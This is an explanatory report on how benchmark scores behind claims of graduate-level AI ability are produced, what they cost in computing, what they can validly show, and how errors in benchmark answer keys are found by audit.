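# How benchmark claims of graduate-level AI ability are checked, and what the scores cost in computing

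## What a claim of graduate-level ability rests on

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. This report concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then write answers to what people ask them. As these models improved, researchers had to keep writing harder tests. By 2023, some tests consisted of questions aimed at people with a doctorate in the relevant field. When a company says today that its model has "PhD-level" or expert ability, it is often referring to a score on one of these tests.

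GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs models through it, and the firm's *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The human experts who checked the questions scored about 81%. Whether this means the model knows more science than people with PhDs depends on much more than the two scores, starting with how answers to 198 questions are converted into a percentage.

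### From question to percentage

GPQA's makers ask people not to post its questions online, where they could end up in a model's training data. So here is an invented question of the same shape, and an easier one than most of the real ones:

> An electron's spin points along the x-axis. A magnetic field along the z-axis then turns it through 60 degrees. What is the probability that a measurement along x still finds the spin pointing in its original direction? (A) 1/4 (B) 1/2 (C) 3/4 (D) 1

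The right answer is (C), because the probability is the square of the cosine of half the angle. Someone who forgets to halve the angle gets (A).

The tester's software puts a question like this into a prompt for the model. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the results page of another testing company, prints the full wording. The prompt gives the question and the four choices, and asks the model to reason step by step and finish with a set sentence that names one letter. The model writes out its reasoning and, if it follows the instructions, ends with that sentence. A short program then searches the text for the sentence, or one of a few close variants, and extracts the letter. The model gets one point if the letter matches the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, and zero otherwise.

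Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that reasons perfectly can still score zero if it words its final answer in an unexpected way. Random guessing earns the point a quarter of the time.

The headline figure is an average of these ones and zeros. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the firm's usual rule, which goes by the name pass@1. Only the model's first answer to a question counts, and if the firm runs the whole test several times, it pools all the runs:

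score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of answers across all the runs, and each p is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Astra's score of 96.3% must pool more than one pass through the 198-question test, because 190 right answers in a single pass would give 96.0% and 191 would give 96.5%. Astra got about seven questions wrong in a typical pass.

Testers call the software and settings that do all this the harness, and they don't all use the same one. GPQA's makers released code for running the test, but testers now mostly write their own version as part of a larger system that runs many models on many benchmarks, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The questions and the four answers stay the same across versions, but the instructions around them can change. For example, Vals AI uses two prompts, one of which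 shows the model five worked examples before the real question, while Artificial Analysis gives instructions and no examples.

### Tokens and computing

A model does a lot of computing between reading the prompt and writing the letter of its answer, and that computing costs money. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Each token takes computing to produce, and developers charge customers by the token. A model that writes pages of working before it answers therefore uses more test-time compute, the computing used to answer, than a model that replies at once.

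Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. The developer carries out these operations before anyone asks the model anything, so the total stays the same however many questions the model later answers.

Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond in two modes. In the ordinary mode, the model used just under 2,000 tokens per question and scored 79.55%. In the "thinking" mode, which lets it write out long reasoning before answering, it used about 10,500 tokens per question and scored 85.86%. The model was the same in both modes, so the extra six points came from how it was run during the test.

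Many models now let users choose how much reasoning the model does, usually through a setting called reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.3% at the "xhigh" setting. Artificial Analysis measured 96.1% at "max", a difference of less than half a question out of 198. A score like Astra's therefore describes the model at a particular setting, and a customer who picks a lower one may get worse results.

### How GPQA came about

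David Rein and colleagues at New York University and the AI company Anthropic released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They wanted questions that clever people would get wrong even with a search engine, and they tested this by having such people try the questions with one.

An expert who held a PhD in the field or was working towards one wrote each GPQA question, with four possible answers. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. Another expert tried the revised version. The question then went to three skilled non-experts, who were well educated in other fields and could use the web without restriction. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as one of its test sets, reports that these non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average.

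The standard version of GPQA has 448 questions. Nearly everyone now uses GPQA Diamond, the subset that looked both hardest and most trustworthy. For a question to get into Diamond, no more than one of the three non-experts could have found the writer's answer. Both experts also had to agree with that answer, or one had to get it right while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most summaries mention only the case where both experts answered correctly.

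The human scores quoted alongside GPQA come from these same checks. Across all the questions the team collected, including some it later dropped, the expert checkers agreed with the writers 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, the checker afterwards described the mistake he or she had made. Counting those cases as correct raises the figure to 74%. The non-experts scored 34%, and blind guessing would score 25%.

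The experts did better on Diamond alone, as expected from the selection rule. LabIndex, an online directory of benchmarks, lists their accuracy there as 81.3%, which is the "about 81%" in the comparison with Astra. The figure is below 100% because the looser half of the rule allowed questions that one of the experts had missed.

People often confuse these figures. Artificial Analysis says that PhD experts reach 65% on Diamond and non-experts 34%, but 65% is the experts' score on the larger collection. Comparing Astra's 96.3% with 65% therefore mixes scores from two different sets of questions, and makes the gap look about twice as wide as it is on Diamond.

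### Humanity's Last Exam

The second big test of this kind, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), is much broader. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for it. Together they described it in *Nature* in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The public version has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Mathematics accounts for 41%, and the rest range from chemistry and engineering to classics and linguistics. About one question in seven requires the model to look at an image.

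The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to supply an answer with a full explanation and put their names to their questions.

HLE's organisers used AI models to find out which questions were hard, a job GPQA's makers gave to people. Contributors had to test each question on leading models before submitting it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the test, says every question was tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without images were also tested on two further versions of o1. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have been lucky. The organisers logged more than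 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. Each question got one to three reviews to make it precise enough for a machine to grade. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best of what remained. This process left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set to check later whether a model had merely overfitted to the public ones. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, and the answer key contains errors. After the release, the organisers paid for reports of mistakes and removed questions whose answers a model could find by searching the web.

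This procedure made low scores almost guaranteed for the first models tested on HLE. GPT-4o and o1 were among the models that had tried the questions beforehand, and the organisers had thrown out nearly everything those models could answer. GPT-4o then got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. The organisers presented such results as a sign of how far models lagged behind human experts, though Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". The scores were above zero mainly because a model that fails a question once will sometimes get it right on another try. Scores from later models are easier to interpret because those models had no part in choosing the questions, although by then their developers could download the whole public set.

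Grading HLE takes more effort than grading GPQA. Only 24% of HLE questions are multiple choice, and those have at least five options. The others ask for a short exact answer, which a model may write in a different form from the answer key, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Testers therefore give a second language model the question, the response and the recorded answer, and instruct it to decide only whether the two answers match, without trying to solve the problem. This means an HLE score depends on the grading model as well as the model being tested.

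### Two tests closer to research

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of original problems in advanced mathematics, sorted into tiers by difficulty, with answers that a computer can check. The hardest, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems.

CritPt (pronounced "critical point") tries to test the ability to do physics research, which exam questions cannot measure. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes its 71 unpublished problems, which more than 50 physicists drew from their own work. Zhu, Tian and colleagues estimate that the problems are about as hard as a warm-up project for a junior graduate student.

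### Where the scores stand in late 2026

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 got 39% on the Diamond questions. Astra's 96.3% is among the highest scores measured since. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a site that tracks results from many testers, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.4%, from a run by Epoch AI in October 2026. The gap between the two scores is a fifth of one question, and the two testers used different harnesses, so the scores don't show which model is better.

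A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the ceiling that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Vals AI's final table, from September 2026, has 26 entries at 90% or above, and the top ten lie within four or five questions of one another. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is one question ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which costs more than six times as much per token. A one-question lead is very weak evidence that the cheaper model is better at science.

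Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models and has archived the old results. Artificial Analysis still publishes GPQA scores but leaves them out of its Intelligence Index, the composite score it uses to rank models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated" and said the same of many other tests built the same way. It advises anyone writing a new test to give up at least one of the features that made GPQA convenient. The questions could include images, take far longer to work through, have answers that are hard to grade, or lie beyond what human experts can do.

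Scores on HLE have risen quickly too. The *Nature* paper lists 25.3% for GPT-5, a 2025 model and the best in its table. In 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, then the highest score on its list, using only the 2,158 questions that need no image. That leaves far more room for improvement than GPQA does, but Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the original HLE "Legacy". Its replacement is HLE-Diamond, a version that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cut to 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. They also refined the questions further, and 272 of them include images, so a score on HLE-Diamond is not directly comparable with the 55.5%.

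OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and called that test saturated as well.

CritPt at first seemed likely to stay difficult for longer. In September 2025 the best score Zhu and colleagues got from any model was 5.7%, from GPT-5, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. The test has since been revised, and the new version, CritPt v2, has 70 problems and gives models a tool for running code. At its launch, seven leading models all solved the same 30 problems in all five of their attempts. Each must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full set, and probably more, since they presumably solved some of the other problems in some attempts. The two versions differ, so the rise from 12.6% is only a rough guide to progress, but it is large for about a year. Artificial Analysis has already dropped those 30 problems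 from the version that counts towards its index, which leaves 40.

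## Deciding what the test can show

A score of 96.3% describes a model's answers to 198 questions. Calling the model "PhD-level" is a much bigger claim, and people use the term to mean different things. It could mean that the model passes tests that people with PhDs pass, or that it could do the job of someone with a PhD. So the first check is to write out what the score is supposed to prove, and to find the steps in the argument from the score to that conclusion.

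Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) set out a method for deciding what educational tests can show, and AI researchers have since borrowed it. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains, the method has two steps. The tester first states what the score is supposed to mean, including every inference between the score and the decision someone will base on it, and then weighs the evidence for each inference. The aim is to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

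### From answers to a decision

Kane's chain usually has four links, which *Validation of educational assessments* lays out in order. Applied to Astra, they are:

1. **Scoring.** Astra's 96.3% accurately records how well it answered the 198 questions.
2. **Generalisation.** Astra would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** Since Astra beats PhD-level experts on such questions, it can also match them at scientific work outside the test.
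4. **Decision.** A laboratory can therefore give Astra work that it would otherwise give to a scientist.

Scoring can fail if the answer key is wrong or the software misreads an answer letter. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) points out that a faulty scoring system damages the whole argument, however good the evidence for the other links. Scoring errors matter more for Astra than for a weaker model because Astra misses only about seven questions per run, so a few errors in the key could account for a large share of its mistakes.

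Judging generalisation requires a definition of "the same kind". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that machine-learning researchers mostly use "generalisation" for a property of the model. Kane's use is closer to whether a result would hold up in a repeat of the test. GPQA Diamond isn't a random sample of graduate science, since its makers kept questions on which the experts largely agreed. A laboratory can therefore infer little from a good score about questions on which experts disagree, which are common in research. The inference from the score to other questions also fails if Astra saw the test questions during training. Unpublished problems such as CritPt's test generalisation more directly.

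Most claims of PhD-level ability are weakest at extrapolation, the step from a test score to skills the test didn't cover. When a person does well in a hard chemistry exam, an employer can usually assume they have other skills too, because they have probably spent years in laboratories, planned experiments, and learned to notice when a result looks wrong. A model can reach the same score without any of that experience, so the only way to find out whether it has those other skills is to test them.

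Whether Astra's error rate on Diamond is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone would catch it. A student checking homework might accept it, but a drug company that acts on unchecked answers probably wouldn't.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which adapts Kane's method to machine learning, says that bigger claims depend on more inferences and advises researchers to concentrate on the weakest ones. The claim that Astra can replace a scientist depends on all four links, while the claim that it answers hard multiple-choice science questions more accurately than the experts who checked them requires little beyond sound scoring and a fair comparison with those experts.

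### How benchmark makers support their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers provide this kind of support. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that didn't fit, which left 522. Finally, 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

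For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what ability the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, what task they chose, how they scored it, and what they claimed from the results. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and a model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the key. To test the method, two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

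Most papers (78%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 37% used stand-ins for real work, a category that includes exam-style science questions like GPQA's. Only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% compared models with a human baseline. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt came out too late to be in the sample, so these figures describe general practice in the field, not those two tests.

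Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their findings, each with a checklist that benchmark builders can follow and readers can use to examine a finished benchmark. The first recommendation is to define the ability precisely, say what the test leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. GPQA's headline figure does poorly by this standard because it is a single number that covers three sciences and mixes knowledge with reasoning.

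A test should also keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. GPQA falls short here too, since a model can lose a point for a badly worded final sentence.

The checklist also covers how benchmark makers choose questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers. The checklist also recommends asking the same question in several forms, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

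GPQA follows their advice about reused material more closely, because it uses newly commissioned questions. Many benchmarks reuse old exams or earlier test sets, so a model is more likely to have already seen the questions.

### What a short question leaves out

A GPQA question takes at most a few pages of working and has one right answer. Scientists often work on a problem for months, produce results that nobody can check against an answer key, and have to be right consistently.

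Tests of longer work give much lower scores. Artificial Analysis, the source of Astra's 96.3% score, also runs AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out projects that would take weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

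*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of original research. Models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early version of the test uses only one paper, whose technique may be unusually hard to match.

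Neither result means that models can't do research at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits models partly because software can check each proof. Ability in one kind of advanced work is weak evidence of ability in another.

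Epoch AI has tested models on work with no single right answer by giving them tasks that its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

GPT-6 Astra, the model in the running claim, took part in an earlier round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models were given 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

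Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The researchers count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in.

One of Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to a claim about scientific ability. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A scientist would be expected to suspect the setup first, and no GPQA question tests for that habit.

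The trial is limited evidence against the PhD-level claim. Epoch's staff analyse data and write about AI, so the tasks involve no chemistry or biology. The researchers also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and leaving out tasks that models have mastered lowers the average.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects from many more trades, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional produced, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later gave 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but the testers had also improved the software around the models, which probably accounts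 for some of the rise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra.

Most chemists would also do badly at architecture and animation, so Astra's 21% doesn't show that it lacks a chemist's skills. The score does count against the broader reading of "PhD-level", in which a model can take over most of the work educated people do at a computer.

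Reliability is hard to see in an average score. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built Humanity's First Exam to measure it. The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related variants, they averaged 85.8%.

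Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. Models would presumably do better on easy questions that weren't selected this way. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and GPQA questions contain only text. The 85.8% therefore doesn't apply directly to GPQA, but the same kind of gap could exist there.

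Suppose a laboratory asks Astra every Diamond question four times and counts only the questions that it gets right all four times. If Astra always misses the same questions, the score stays at 96.3%. If every question has the same 3.7% chance of going wrong on each try, the score becomes:

0.963 × 0.963 × 0.963 × 0.963 = 0.860

That is 86.0%, or about 20 fewer questions. The real figure must be between the two, but the published average doesn't show where. A laboratory planning to rely on Astra would want the results for each question.

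### Recall or reasoning

Even within the test, people disagree about which ability produces the score. Kane's four links don't cover this separately. Researchers who applied his method to the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, added a link called "explanation" for whether the ability named in the claim accounts for the scores.

The newsletter From the New World argues that GPQA measures highly specific knowledge and that companies are wrong to call it a test of reasoning. The argument starts from the non-experts whose wrong answers helped decide which questions were hard enough. They could presumably reason well but lacked years of study in the subject.

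Astra's lead of about 15 points over the experts could come mostly from broader recall. A specialist in one branch of organic chemistry may have half forgotten the others, while a language model was trained on more text than anyone could read.

The selection process shows that reasoning without specialist knowledge usually isn't enough to answer these questions, but not that knowledge alone is enough. In the invented question about electron spin, a student has to remember the rule about half the angle and then apply it correctly. An organic chemist who responded to the newsletter gave a harder example, whose answer was 16. The chemist thought that most people with a PhD in the subject would have to write out the possible molecules to answer it, and might still fail.

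The Vals AI results for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggest that the score doesn't depend on recall alone. The model gained about six points when it could reason at length, although it had learned nothing new between the two runs. Some of the gain might still come from better recall, since writing out a problem can help a model find a relevant fact. Bean and colleagues propose separating recall from reasoning by testing the necessary facts on their own and adjusting the score for the ones a model doesn't know. Until someone does this for GPQA, it is safest to say that the test measures how well a model uses specialist knowledge in short problems. A high score is therefore better evidence that Astra knows a great deal of science than that it reasons better than scientists.

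### Whether a flawed test can still track ability

There is still a good argument for taking GPQA seriously. Models that do well on one hard test tend to do well on others, including tests with quite different flaws. If GPQA scores were mostly an accident of how its makers chose the questions, they would be unlikely to agree with scores in mathematics or programming. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the statistical point that many imperfect measurements of an ability can together give a good estimate of it.

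Epoch AI relies on the same idea in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on it with 169 points. The two models are also level on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table, at about 21% each. The agreement is looser for Fable 5.1, which had 166 points on Epoch's scale but tied with Astra on the staff tasks.

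Test results can agree for another reason, however. If a school gave everyone from age five to sixteen a spelling test and a long-jump test, the results would agree closely because older children do better at both, even though spelling and jumping are different abilities. Size can have a similar effect among language models. Larger models, which have more adjustable numbers for training to set, tend to do better at almost everything.

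Kearns tried to separate size from ability. Psychologists commonly assume that a few hidden abilities, plus some random error, produce a person's test scores. When researchers apply this to language models, the main "ability" that comes out is largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have a different method, which predicts scores from size or from a summary of other scores, but it makes no allowance for errors in the tests. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. In simplified form:

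ability = effect of size + other differences between models

test score = weight × ability + error

The weight represents how strongly a given test depends on a given ability. A full version includes several abilities, and each test can depend on more than one.

Kearns fitted this method to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores, using the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, an older set of reasoning tasks. It fitted the data better than the psychologists' method, after allowing for complexity, and the factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

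These results partly support both sides. Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from size, so it is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it looks. But the estimated abilities also helped predict results on new tasks, which they couldn't have done if the scores were only noise. The data didn't include GPQA Diamond, so the study can't show which abilities GPQA depends on.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on more practical grounds. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has studied where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. The classic example of that progress is ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a picture. In 2012 a neural network beat the other programs on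 it by a wide margin, which helped start the boom in the kind of AI that now runs chatbots.

A benchmark can help researchers choose between two methods even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as the better method scores higher. If errors in the answer key lower both scores by three points, the choice stays the same. GPQA worked well for this purpose until it became saturated.

Short tests can also help explain failures on long ones. When a model fails a project that would take weeks, the cause might be poor reasoning, a lost file or a misunderstanding of what the client wanted. Epoch AI argues that reasoning benchmarks are still useful for this reason, provided they are hard enough for models to fail.

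But the claim about Astra compares a model with people, and the fact that different tests rank models similarly can't support that comparison. GPQA may correctly rank Astra above GPT-4 and still be a poor guide to whether Astra or a chemist would do better in a laboratory. The chemist has skills that GPQA doesn't measure, and the staff trial suggests that Astra still lacks some of them.

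## Checking the answer key

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point. Astra misses only about seven of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions in a typical pass. It may have answered every question correctly if the key is wrong on those seven, but errors elsewhere in the key would mean it got points for wrong answers.

### How wrong answers get into a key

Some errors in answer keys are slips. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, found one in the key to a high-school exam. The listed answer was that neither type of inference was justified, but the correct choice was inference to a population.

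Other errors come from what the question writer believed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) about speculative decoding, a method for running language models faster in which one model drafts the next few tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The correct acceptance rate is 1, because the two sets of probabilities are identical. The writer had recorded "less than 1", reasoning that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Such rounding differences do occur in practice, but the question was about the algorithm.

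Some questions have no single right answer. Another HLE question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it. In theory it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

Benchmark makers then concentrate these errors when they select for hard questions. HLE's organisers, for example, kept questions that leading models failed. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the model answered correctly and the key was wrong, and the filter kept both kinds of question. Suppose 5% of the roughly 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had a wrong key, and nearly all of those passed because the models didn't make the writer's mistake. Wrong keys would then make up about 27% of the roughly 13,000 questions that passed.

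Reviewers presumably caught some of these later, but the five-minute limit on checking a solution meant that they could skip the hardest ones.

GPQA had a milder form of the same risk. Its makers preferred questions that skilled non-experts got wrong, and non-experts will usually be marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key. But two experts also had to answer each question, and their agreement with the question's writer gives some protection.

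### How an audit works

Auditors first choose which questions to recheck, because rechecking everything is expensive. Experts then work out their own answers, someone settles the disagreements, and the auditors correct or remove the bad questions.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, 731 of which are public. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that grade them. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and this identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole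 set was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro.

The engineers had to form their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis. This matters because it is much easier to talk oneself into a recorded answer than to reach it independently. The weakness is that both counts omit any broken tasks among the other 445, which the filter didn't flag.

Experts also disagree with each other. For *SALUS* (2026), two PhD students separately checked 298 tasks in which a model must turn a question into a database query. They agreed on 86% of the tasks, and two professors decided the rest. The team then compared its verdicts with errors that other people had already reported. The students disagreed on nearly one task in seven even though a reviewer can run the query and look at the result, which makes these disputes easier to settle than one about snakefly diets.

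In the sciences, auditors can also search the published literature. This helps with questions of fact, such as a regulation or a melting point, but is little help with a long derivation that nobody has published.

Whether reviewers correct the answer key or remove questions also affects the score. Correcting the key keeps the test the same length, while removing questions changes what the test covers. For some questions, neither is possible because the experts can't establish the right answer.

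### Using models' answers to find bad questions

The easiest way to choose questions for an audit is to start with the ones models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. This turned up two wrong answer keys out of 73 questions. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on a picture or on an earlier question that the models couldn't see.

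Agreement between models is a stronger clue that the answer key is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Of the 69 questions that ended up disputed, the key was wrong on 63, and the answer the models shared was right on 61.

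A more general method uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, begin with an assumption that anyone who quotes an average score is already making, which is that the average sums up how good a model is. If that holds, a result from the theory of testing gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

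chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(z − θ))

This is the Rasch model, where θ is the AI model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. It implies that more capable AI models are more likely to get any given question right. So across many AI models, success on one question should go together with a high total score. If it doesn't, something may be wrong with the question.

Here is an invented example with six models, where 1 means that the model's answer matched the key.

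| Model | Score on whole test | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 95% | 1 | 0 |

A model's score on the whole test has a correlation of 0.89 with success on question A and −0.61 with success on question B. On B, weak models sometimes match the key, but strong models never do. This would happen if the key were wrong, strong models answered correctly, and weak models picked answers at random.

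Truong and colleagues combine this with two related measures, which compare each question with the other questions instead of with the total. They tried the method on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. It found the invalid questions faster than simpler rules did, but each measure missed some, and the share of invalid questions dropped quickly further down the list. In the best result across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. This figure doesn't measure what share of all the flawed questions the method found.

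A sound question can also show a negative correlation if it depends on a different skill from the rest of the test. GPQA mixes three sciences, so a model that is strong in physics and weak in organic chemistry could produce one. The method also works only if models disagree. If every top model gets a question right, their answers can't show whether the key is correct, and if every model gets it wrong, there's no correlation to calculate.

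Another problem with hard questions is that strong models can agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a method from the same family on 19,164 questions from many benchmarks and flagged 874. Six of these were among the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the data, slightly fewer than the seven or eight expected from random picking. In the typical case, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on the same option, which was wrong according to the key. The paper treats GPQA's key as correct and concludes that the strong models were misled by a tempting wrong option. But an error in the key would produce the same pattern, so an expert has to work through the six questions to determine which explanation is right.

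### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, noticed that some of the recorded answers to HLE's chemistry and biology questions looked wrong while it was testing its agents on them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit that followed. FutureHouse ran a literature-searching agent on the 321 chemistry and biology questions that need no image, and brought in independent experts. Published research supported about half of the recorded answers and directly contradicted about 30%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how one read the question.

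FutureHouse's figure was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, or roughly 81 to 105 of the 321 questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reproduces some of the disputed questions, and the case against the answer key is stronger for some than for others. One question is how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so that an ampule must be used at once, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a slide on a California government website that could have misled the question writer.

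The snakefly question is a bad exam question, but it is weaker evidence because FutureHouse found no support for the official answer rather than finding something that contradicts it. According to the answer key, adult snakeflies have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found reports of nectar feeding in related insects but not in snakeflies, and admits that someone may once have recorded it.

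HLE's organisers responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They said the figure would be 25% under a rule close to FutureHouse's, in which one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

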